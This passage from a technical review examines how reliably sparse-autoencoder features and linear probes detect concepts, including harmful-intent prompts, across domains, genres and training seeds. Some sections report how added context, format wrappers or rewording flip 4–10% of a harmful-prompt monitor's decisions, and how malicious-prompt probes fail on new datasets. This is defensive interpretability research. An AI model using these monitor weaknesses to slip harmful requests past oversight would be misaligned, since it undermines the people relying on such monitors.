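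On the papers, training on text chosen by any of the selection methods worked better than further training on all of OpenWebText. This supports the frequency argument, since all the text came from the same collection and only the selection differed. On the instructions, dictionaries trained on keyword results did much worse, while those trained on dense retrieval results held up better. Muhamed and colleagues also trained for several passes on the seed itself, which improved the scores on papers but worsened them on instructions.

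The two test sets share a subject and differ mainly in form. If repeated training on the seed had improved how the dictionary represents physics concepts, scores should have risen on both. Instead, they rose on papers and fell on instructions, which suggests that the dictionary learned something specific to the papers, such as their layout and stock phrases. It can't simply have memorised the seed, because scores also improved on papers outside the training data. Muhamed and colleagues also conclude that repeated passes can overfit the structure or template of the seed text. Keyword search may fail similarly, because it favours documents worded like the seed, whereas dense retrieval can find the same physics in different words.

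A difference in topics could also explain part of the result. The instruction set's name indicates that it was based on arXiv physics, so the topics are probably close, but Muhamed and colleagues don't report checking whether they are.

The result matters for hazard corpora because they are small, and repeating them is the easiest way to get more training tokens. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, discussed in the previous section, found that repeating a modest set of activations does little harm. But it tested its mathematics and code dictionaries only on held-out text from their own domains, where this kind of overfitting would not show up.

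But perplexity is a score for the whole dictionary, so the test doesn't show which physics features stopped working on instructions, or whether any did. Muhamed and colleagues looked at rare concepts separately, using only papers. They listed the ten tokens each feature promotes most strongly in the model's output, then counted how many rare physics tokens appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained with dense retrieval covered a larger share of these tokens than one trained on all of OpenWebText. But this method counts words, so it cannot distinguish a feature for a concept from a feature for the concept's usual name.

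The specialised dictionaries also helped correct a biased classifier. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to identify professions from biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and removed the features that carried gender. Among the four combinations of gender and profession, the lowest accuracy was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with one fine-tuned on text retrieved using five biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly eliminated the difference, raising the figures to 89.0% and 89.5% respectively. The search examples and the test were both biographies, so this is another gain within one format.

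### Astronomy and machine learning

Another way to measure how much a dictionary depends on its domain is to train two on different subjects and count the features they share. O'Neill, who led the medical study, had already done this with Wu and other colleagues in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained some dictionaries on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and others on 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, representing each abstract as one vector from an OpenAI embedding model. The findings may not carry over to the dictionaries an auditor would use, which are trained on the token-by-token activations inside a model that writes text.

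Each feature in one dictionary was matched to the feature in the other with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most features had no close match, and matches were worse in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features.

Chance accounts for some of the mismatch, since Paulo and Belrose found that most features fail to recur when only the random starting point changes. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) finds that training on text outside a model's pretraining distribution makes features less likely to recur across random starts, which could be a problem for a hazard corpus of synthetic text. But chance probably doesn't fully explain the astronomy result, because more than 1,100 directions recurred almost exactly across dictionaries of three different sizes trained on the same corpus with 16 features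 active per abstract.

Both dictionaries had a small set of features for roughly the same concepts where the two domains overlapped. The astronomy dictionary had a group of eight features for machine-learning topics, such as regression and transformers, and their average similarity to their closest counterparts in the other dictionary was 0.59. To check whether the meanings matched too, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the astronomy features' descriptions with their counterparts' and had a language model use them to predict when the astronomy features would fire. The correlation with actual firing fell by only 0.07.

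They also found ten pairs of features with almost identical directions (a similarity above 0.95) and very similar firing patterns, but unrelated meanings. In one pair, the astronomy feature was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and the machine-learning feature "Subgraphs and their representations". The direction may respond to something the two subjects have in common, possibly just similar wording, while the label depends on which abstracts the researchers read. Similarly, a label written from hazard papers describes what the feature picks out in those papers, but the same direction might respond to something harmless in other text.

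### Medical features on unseen collections

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested whether descriptions of dictionary features stay accurate on new text. They trained dictionaries on embeddings from CURE, a collection of clinical questions and about 245,000 passages drawn mostly from biomedical articles. An extra loss term encouraged a question and the passages answering it to activate similar features. A language model then described each feature using texts from CURE, and the same model used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on other texts. Bouchacourt and Brison reused the descriptions unchanged on five medical collections not used in training.

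For the main dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the five other collections. The labels kept some predictive value on every collection but lost between a quarter and half of it outside CURE. Distance from the training genre explains only part of the drop. The highest of the five correlations was on a set of medical articles similar to CURE, but a nutrition collection built mostly from PubMed documents scored 0.26, lower than two collections of web-forum questions and web pages at 0.29.

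This is the most direct evidence so far that features from a narrow corpus keep some of their meaning elsewhere, but it applies only to features that have already fired. For each feature, Bouchacourt and Brison sampled texts on which it was among the 20 strongest and texts on which it was inactive, then tested whether the two groups could be told apart using the feature's description. This doesn't measure sensitivity, because a feature that fired on only one in ten relevant texts could still score well if those firings fitted its description.

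A feature can miss a concept even in text from the training collection. In one example, the search was for what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer recommended blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, but used neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". The features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" were both at zero for this passage. It ranked 23rd in the search results, while a passage about acne patients that did use such words ranked fourth. Only 64 features could be active per text in this dictionary, so the two features may have had positive scores that were too low to be among the 64.

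### Whether narrow training makes features too specific

Narrow training might also cause features to split too finely. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with a "red triangle" feature instead of separate "red" and "triangle" features. The combined feature can reconstruct a red triangle equally well with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

Whether the combination justifies its own feature depends on how often it occurs. With a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, the combined feature reduces the loss by 0.1 each time a red triangle appears. If that happens once per million tokens, the average reduction is tiny, and nearly any other concept would be a better use of the feature. If it happens once per thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.0001 per token. Under the simple loss from the previous section, giving the feature to a new concept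 with frequency $p$ reduces the average loss by $0.9p$, so the new concept would have to occur more than about once per 9,000 tokens to be a better use of the feature. Narrow text makes some combinations very common and contains fewer separate concepts that could use the features instead.

When asked whether training data could be too narrow, a researcher on the Qwen refusal comparison similarly guessed that a dictionary of the same size, with few concepts to learn, might use its spare features for niche combinations. The worst combinations for an auditor would be those that include the format. A feature for "this disease in a multiple-choice question" would slightly reduce the penalty during training on exam questions, but it might not activate when the disease appears in a letter. This is a prediction based on the training loss, and the medical study did not look for such features.

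O'Neill and colleagues argue the opposite, that broad training causes feature splitting and feature absorption. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so the general feature fails to detect them. They expect a dictionary confined to one domain to have less of both problems, but they report no measurement of either. They note that a standard test for absorption, which uses features for a word's first letter, is not much use for medicine. Their largest dictionary would have been a good place to look for over-splitting, because it had about a million features and was trained on 49 million tokens, or fewer than 50 per feature.

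Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Muhamed and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on physics improved perplexity, but the features were no easier to explain than the OpenWebText baseline's. They connect this to the abstracts study, in which features became harder to predict from their labels as dictionaries grew, probably because the features were more fine-grained. Splitting features more finely could be fairly harmless in that study, though. Astronomy dictionaries of all three sizes had a general feature for periodicity, and the largest added one for near-periodic variation in blazars, a type of very bright galactic centre. This doesn't establish that the general feature in the largest dictionary still fired on every abstract about blazars.

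Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss to favour broader features. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples. Their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, replaces the average with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2. The tilted loss is about 2.4 when $t = 1$ and 2.9 when $t = 10$, so reducing the larger loss becomes the priority.

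Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, dictionaries fine-tuned this way had features that fired more widely and covered more rare tokens, and the features' explanations better predicted when they fired. Broader features give less precise control over individual concepts, but that may be a good trade for an auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing things. Muhamed and colleagues report these results for physics papers and toxic text, so it is unknown whether the broader features would also have done better on the physics instructions.

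## Why a feature can stay silent on text that carries its concept

A short calculation on each token determines whether a feature fires, regardless of how broad its training text was. A new context can weaken a concept's signal so much that the feature doesn't fire. Training can also leave gaps in a feature that make it miss the concept even in familiar text, and researchers won't find these gaps by reading the passages they use to label the feature.

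### The firing rule

A feature's score depends on the angle between the activation and the feature's encoder direction. For feature $i$, projecting the activation onto that direction and adding the bias gives

$$s_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i = \|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos\varphi_i + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder direction (a row of $W_{enc}$), $\varphi_i$ is the angle between it and the activation $x$, and $b_i$ is the bias. The feature fires only if $s_i$ exceeds its threshold. L1 dictionaries have a threshold of zero, but a negative bias has the same effect as a positive threshold. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also stop firing because other features' scores rose while its own stayed the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that BatchTopK, a variant that distributes the active features across a batch of tokens, estimates a fixed threshold for use after training.

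Suppose a feature has an encoder direction of length 1, a bias of zero and a threshold of 2. In the training text, the concept contributes a vector of length 3 along the encoder direction, so the score is 3 and the feature fires. In a new context, the model represents the concept just as strongly, but along a direction whose cosine with the encoder direction is 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees). The score is now 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature does not fire.

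Text without the concept might score 0.3. A linear probe using the same direction would still rank 1.8 above 0.3. Even a cut-off of 1.65, set on the old text halfway between 3 and 0.3, would catch the new case. The feature returns zero for both texts, so its AUROC in the new context is 0.5, even though the model's activations separate the two texts.

Whether a feature fires depends on the concept's strength as well as its angle to the feature's direction. At the same cosine, a concept of strength 4 would score 2.4 and the feature would fire. In a new context, the feature is therefore more likely to fire on emphatic passages than on passing mentions, and emphatic passages are what researchers see when they list a feature's strongest examples. A lower threshold would catch more of the weak cases, but it would also let the feature fire on more unrelated concepts, since many of them overlap slightly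 with any given direction.

Other concepts in the same text can also lower a feature's score. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used synthetic data to compare the features that fired on two concepts separately with those that fired on the two combined. The combination activated few unexpected features, but some expected ones failed to fire. The paper offers the tentative explanation that features in a small dictionary blend several concepts, so combining concepts can leave some features below the threshold. The losses were smaller when the data contained 50 or 100 concepts instead of 10, especially in wider dictionaries. The paper describes 100 as the most realistic setting, so the effect may be modest in practice.

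The gap between a probe and a dictionary also appears in real models. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of image models, a linear classifier applied directly to the activations reached an F1 score of 0.998 on a set of ordinary photographs, while the best combinations of dictionary features reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for an L1 dictionary. The classifier received more information from labels, so the dictionaries may not account for the whole gap.

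### Feature splitting

Feature splitting divides one concept among several narrower features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it by asking a model for the first letter of a word, a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. In one general dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for words starting with L, one for lowercase l and one for capital L.

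To count splits, they fitted sparse probes with one feature, then two, and so on. They treated an extra feature as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Features split more in dictionaries with fewer active features per token.

Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to identify. That is fair if the researcher has examples of both lowercase and capitalised words. But an auditor whose labelled examples were all lowercase would choose the lowercase feature and could then miss most of the capitalised words, even though lowercase and capital L differ only in form.

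Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for bread, while a larger one has a feature for bread in recipes and another for bread in reports on food prices. An auditor who uses recipes to select features might find that the recipe feature fires on 95 of 100 recipes. The same feature might fire on only 2 of 100 price reports, but the auditor couldn't tell this from its top examples, which would all be passages about bread, or from its label, which would probably be "bread".

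### Feature absorption

Absorption makes a feature fail to activate on seemingly arbitrary examples of its concept. It happens when one concept always implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". The dictionary can then use one fewer active feature by having the poodle feature also represent "dog", so the dog feature does not activate on text about poodles.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with "dog" as the direction (1, 0) and "poodle" as the direction (0, 1). A passage about a poodle has the activation (1, 1), because a poodle is also a dog, and a passage about any other dog has (1, 0). In a dictionary with one feature for each direction, both features fire on the poodle passage. A second dictionary gives the dog feature the encoder direction (1, −1) and the decoder direction (1, 0), and gives the poodle feature the encoder direction (0, 1) and the decoder direction (1, 1). On (1,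 0), only the dog feature fires, and the copy is (1, 0). On (1, 1), the dog feature's score is 1 − 1 = 0, so only the poodle feature fires, and the copy is (1, 1). Both copies are exact, and the poodle passage needs one active feature instead of two. With a penalty of 0.1 per active feature, its loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so training favours the second dictionary, whose dog feature does not fire on poodle passages.

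Chanin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a four-feature dictionary on artificial activations built from four known directions. The dictionary recovered all four when the directions occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction stopped firing whenever the more specific direction was present.

They then found it in a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" and its variants fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the spelling direction as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of spelling information. Setting it to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing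 any other feature did, but this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the spelling component from its direction. So the model was using the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the feature labelled for it was at zero.

How often a feature misses its concept depends on the text. If a dog feature fires on every dog except poodles, and poodles make up 2% of the dogs mentioned on general web pages, its sensitivity there is 98%. On a poodle breeders' forum, where poodles might make up 90%, its sensitivity is 10%. The top examples don't reveal these misses either, because they include only passages on which the feature fires. A hazard feature's sensitivity could drop in the same way on text that uses a field's specific terms more often than the examples used to select the feature.

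To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues took words that a linear probe classified correctly but on which every main feature for the letter was silent. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of the probe's correct detections. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, and none of the Gemma dictionaries matched the linear probe. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features contribute to the effect or the main feature fires weakly.

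SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries, now includes a version of this measure. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with a feature that catches seven out of ten cases, which gives it a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 70%. Other features in the dictionary catch the remaining three, but an auditor who monitors only the main feature would miss them.

All of this evidence comes from spelling, where "short" always implies "starts with S". Relations between scientific topics are looser, so we can't infer an absorption rate for them from the spelling results.

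### How often features miss

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses for thousands of features without relying on a particular task or written labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, including the ten that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new passages similar to these. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of new passages on which it fired.

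Most features scored well. Dictionaries with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and those with a million features averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. Larger dictionaries still scored lower after the researchers controlled for how often features fire. At any given size, dictionaries with more active features per token scored higher.

Some features fire much less reliably than average. In one million-feature dictionary, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a written description predicted their firing very well. Of these, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a feature that fires on 80% of such passages overall would fire on five or fewer in a sample of ten about 3% of the time, but it can't plausibly explain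 the 23.

To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had triggered it. The imitations were evidently good, and the features were missing text that people considered the same.

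An auditor would probably get worse results than these. The new passages imitate the old ones, so they test a feature on almost the same kind of text. The study also excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when their own examples were shortened. Together, these filters removed 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries, and they would probably have removed a feature for a rare hazard.

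Anthropic researchers had reported much worse results in a July 2024 note, using a different method. They started with the labels of well-known Claude 3 Sonnet features and had Claude rate how relevant 160,000 snippets of ordinary text were to each label. Only the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions had enough relevant snippets to test. Each did not activate on most of the snippets that contained its concept, including highly relevant ones. The brain feature missed a passage on how axons regrow after injury, the transit feature missed a question about tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

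The two studies define a feature's concept differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Tian's team defined it by the passages on which the feature fires, while Anthropic's team took it from the feature's label. If the brain feature responds only to one style of writing about the brain, it could score well on imitations of its own examples and still miss most neuroscience. Auditors choose and describe features by label, so the Anthropic test is closer to their situation. However, three features are far too few to estimate the typical miss rate.

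Anthropic also looked for other features that fire on the text the main feature misses. The researchers found one that tended to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the main feature did not, and suggested that families of features represent broad topics together. For the tourist concept, a feature for the history of attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not they concerned the brain. The researchers could not find any combination of features they understood that accounted for all the clear instances of a concept.

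### Features that depend on the random seed

Which features a dictionary contains, and so which gaps they have, depends partly on the random starting point, or "seed", of its training. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in a dictionary trained from a different seed. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

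Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's features still appeared in no other. These unshared features were harder to explain on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well when it fired. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor interested in those citations would have found a good feature with one seed and apparently none with the other.

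*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on GPT-2. About half of the features (52%) recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. The unstable features fired less often and tended to track surface details. Their explanations mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing the unstable features worsened the reconstruction only slightly, so a good overall reconstruction score is little evidence that they are reliable.

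As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not random noise. Each seed divided that region differently, much as two surveyors could lay equally valid grids over the same field at different angles. The knowledge may therefore be in the same region each time, even though no single feature reliably marks it.

An auditor with one dictionary can estimate which of its features would recur if it were retrained with a different seed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single training run, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a very small model. The best single predictor of stability was having close neighbours to the feature's direction in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated features to be the stable ones,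 because they thought every seed would have to find them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a method whose results vary from run to run can't be reliably recovering the model's true concepts. However, a feature that recurs can still have the wrong label or stay silent on some text that carries its concept.

### What more training data can and cannot fix

Training on more data makes features more reproducible, but good reconstruction requires much less data than reproducible features do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million tokens. By the same matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the share of BatchTopK features that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million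 tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The share was higher for L1 dictionaries, rising from 28% to 47%.

The paper also proves that the features would converge as the data grows if four conditions hold. The runs must share the same objective, the sample must represent the whole distribution well, training must reach the best solution, and there must be only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. A larger sample helps make the data representative, but if two different dictionaries achieve the same lowest loss, no amount of text will determine which one training finds. This fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained on up to 10 billion tokens and saw the share of unstable features fall at first, then level off at about 8%.

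Training on more data did not systematically reduce absorption either. Dictionaries trained on small samples often had less absorption than the reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. This makes sense because absorption lowers the training loss, and adding more text does not change that.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models do have a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. In dictionaries for two embedding models, about 70% of the features at size 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. In some hierarchies, including geography and species, a general feature faded as the dictionary grew but came back at still larger sizes.

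That recovery conflicts with the rise in absorption that Chanin's team saw in wider dictionaries, although the settings are quite different. The embedding models produce one vector per text, and Peng and colleagues stress that the theory holds only if the number of active features is right. Their result also concerns common concepts, not rare hazards.

### Dictionary designs that reduce these faults

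Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to reduce absorption. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Later, more specific features can't fill gaps left by the early ones, so the early ones have to stay general. In a toy test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a Matryoshka dictionary recovered the general features that a standard dictionary had absorbed. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design substantially reduces splitting and absorption on SAEBench but doesn't eliminate them.

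Other designs have similar benefits. *Tree SAE*, which builds the hierarchy into the dictionary, is competitive with Matryoshka on both faults, and the two methods beat TopK. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency term to the training loss and reports the least splitting and absorption among the methods that keep reconstruction accurate. It does not count Matryoshka as one of those methods.

For stability across seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

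| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features. It removes most of the instability and lowers explained variance by less than two percentage points. The researchers also pooled features from many seeds, kept those that recurred most often and briefly retrained the result, which gave a more stable dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy. That method requires training several dictionaries first. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead train a single dictionary and fix the product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at one. This improved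 agreement between seeds and cut the share of features that never fire from about 20% to nearly zero in small L1 dictionaries.

Improving one property can worsen another. L1 dictionaries are the most stable in the table, but Tian and colleagues found them the least sensitive of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and among the least sensitive on Pythia 160M. Allowing more features to fire on each token reduces absorption and raises sensitivity, but makes TopK features less likely to recur with a new seed. In every design Tian and colleagues tested, even Matryoshka, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

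## Reworded prompts, new genres and new datasets

Even a stable and sensitive feature can be the wrong one to monitor, because researchers choose features using one labelled dataset and usually want to check text from somewhere else. Several studies have measured how well the chosen features work on such text, using general dictionaries and mostly English text. Most also fit a linear probe to the same examples. If the probe still works on the new text and the features don't, the model's activations must still carry the distinction.

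### The same request in a different wrapper

Rewording the instructions around a text seems to do little harm to a feature's accuracy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) chose features that predicted whether a passage contained the answer to a question, then wrote five new versions of the instructions that introduced the passage. The accuracy of the features and of a linear probe hardly changed. But the passage, the question and their order stayed the same, so this was a very mild test.

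Adding material around a request changes feature values more than small edits do. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 English prompts and, keeping each request intact, added irrelevant context, put the prompt in a format wrapper, or made small edits to punctuation and wording. They then compared each feature's value at the same point in the request before and after the change. In all 27 public dictionaries they tested, context and wrappers moved features more than small edits did, by a factor of about three on average. The measure counts only features that moved consistently up or consistently down, so it doesn't show how many stopped firing.

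Mei and Ma tested whether such shifts matter to a safety monitor. They trained linear classifiers on dictionary features from unaltered prompts to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On altered prompts the AUROC stayed above 0.90, but 4.2–9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it can stay high while individual decisions change. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a harmful prompt's score drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the classifier now misses it, even if the prompt still ranks above nearly every harmless one.

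The two classifiers drew on 415 and 862 features, but resetting about 20 of them to their original values reversed roughly 72% of the errors. Failure depended on how close the prompt's score had been to the cut-off and whether the shifts in feature values together pushed it closer or further away. The size of the shifts alone predicted failure poorly, and taking account of the classifier's weight on each feature helped only a little. An auditor who monitors a single feature has no others to compensate if that one shifts.

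### Whether a question can be answered

Heindrich and colleagues also changed the genre of the text, and their results were far less consistent. They studied answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. To find features that detect it, they searched dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions. They fitted a simple classifier to each of the best features and tested it unchanged on four other datasets.

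Two of these datasets, IDK and BoolQ, also consisted of passages and questions. IDK's questions were in the style of SQuAD, and BoolQ's were yes-or-no questions. The third dataset contained questions about the result of an equation, some with a value for every variable and some with one value missing. The fourth contained questions about the age of a well-known actor or of somebody with an invented name.

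On SQuAD itself, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probe about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Neither was reliable on the other datasets. In the later of the two layers tested, a few features matched the probe on IDK, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. Several features and the probe did well on equations in that layer but considerably worse in the earlier one. The features transferred poorly to BoolQ. Most results were worse when the researchers started from BoolQ instead of SQuAD.

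They then searched each dataset separately and found a feature with an accuracy above 80% for each one. In the earlier layer, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those selected using SQuAD. The dictionary already contained usable features, but the usual selection method had missed them.

Suppose feature A is right on 80% of SQuAD and 50% of the celebrity questions, while feature B is right on 60% and 85%. Anyone choosing with SQuAD labels will pick A, even though B is much better on the celebrity questions. Picking several features doesn't necessarily help. Groups of up to five raised accuracy on SQuAD but generally did no better elsewhere than the best single feature, presumably because the whole group was chosen with SQuAD labels.

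Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is the dictionaries' training objective and feature splitting. Alternatively, the model may have no general concept of answerability. It may represent an undefined variable and an unfamiliar name quite differently, even though a researcher gives them the same label. This fits the finding that probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot.

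The main results use each feature's score *before* the threshold sets low values to zero. After that step, many features were inactive and the search found fewer useful ones, although some still transferred well. An auditor who records only whether a feature fires would therefore have fewer useful features than the main results show.

### Harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that linear probes beat features on new data. They had expected features to do better. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between two datasets. They thought a classifier limited to a few features would be more likely to rely on the essential concepts.

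They tried to detect prompts in which the user wants help to cause harm, whether or not the model refuses. The 4,046 training examples came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for an innocent task, such as a word count. The 3,850 off-distribution examples came from other collections and used other kinds of disguise and other innocent tasks.

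A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the off-distribution set. The best single feature could not fit even the training data properly, although it sometimes came close to the probe on the new data after the dictionary had further training. A sparse probe with around 20 features fitted the training data and did well on unseen examples from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The gap was fairly small once the probe had five or more features. Still, it was the sparse probe that lost accuracy under the shift, although the researchers had expected it to be more robust than the linear probe.

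Part of the gap between the dictionaries and the linear probe came from the dictionaries' training text. The original dictionaries were trained on the chat model's activations on web-style text. Fine-tuning them on chat data that included the model's replies closed about half the gap. This agrees with the comparison of web and chat text for refusal in Qwen. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked about as well.

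Smith and colleagues then added the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's fine-tuning text, repeating them different numbers of times, but this made no significant difference. They also reset some features at random before fine-tuning, in case the existing features had left no room for new ones, and that didn't help either.

This result suggests that simply adding hazard text may not produce a better hazard feature. However, Anthropic did get new, more specific features when it added bioweapons text to a dictionary's training mixture. The results may differ because a topic within biology has its own vocabulary and facts, whereas harmful intent can accompany almost any subject. The DeepMind experiments were also noisy and the fine-tuning was short, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

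Poor feature selection can't account for all of the lost performance. Smith and colleagues fitted another linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on all the features. On familiar test data, its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the real activations. On the off-distribution set, the gap was 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt from that set, the probe on real activations would rank about one in the wrong order, while the probes on reconstructions would misrank 40 to 50.

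The researchers offer four possible explanations and suspect a combination of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not capture it with a few features. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly, or it may lack some of them. It may also represent accidental differences between the datasets as well as it represents harm, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the right features.

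The researchers had already seen one such accident in an early version of the experiment, where one of the best features fired on question marks because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. The probe that scored 0.999 was therefore trained on data the researchers had cleaned with the help of a dictionary.

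There is some independent evidence that dictionaries learn concepts imperfectly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known concepts and kept certain combinations out of the training data. Dictionaries recovered the concepts less well in those new combinations. To test whether the encoder or the learned directions were responsible, the researchers replaced the encoder, which computes all its scores in a single step, with a slower method that searches for the best set of features for each activation. This method worked almost perfectly with the true directions but still failed with the dictionary's own, so the learned directions were the main cause.

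A hazard in an unfamiliar genre is often a new combination of familiar concepts, so this result may well apply to audits. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes can fail on new combinations. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a straight boundary between concepts can become curved in the activations, and no linear probe can match a curved boundary everywhere. If so, a probe's failure on new text is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

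### Holding out whole datasets

Near-perfect transfer like that of the DeepMind probe is unusual. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests probes for malicious prompts whose accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. Accuracy can be near zero if a test set contains only one class and the probe assigns nearly every prompt to the other. Part of the contrast with the DeepMind result may come from measuring accuracy rather than AUROC. The DeepMind team also cleaned its data and trained on harmless prompts with alarming text, which many datasets lack.

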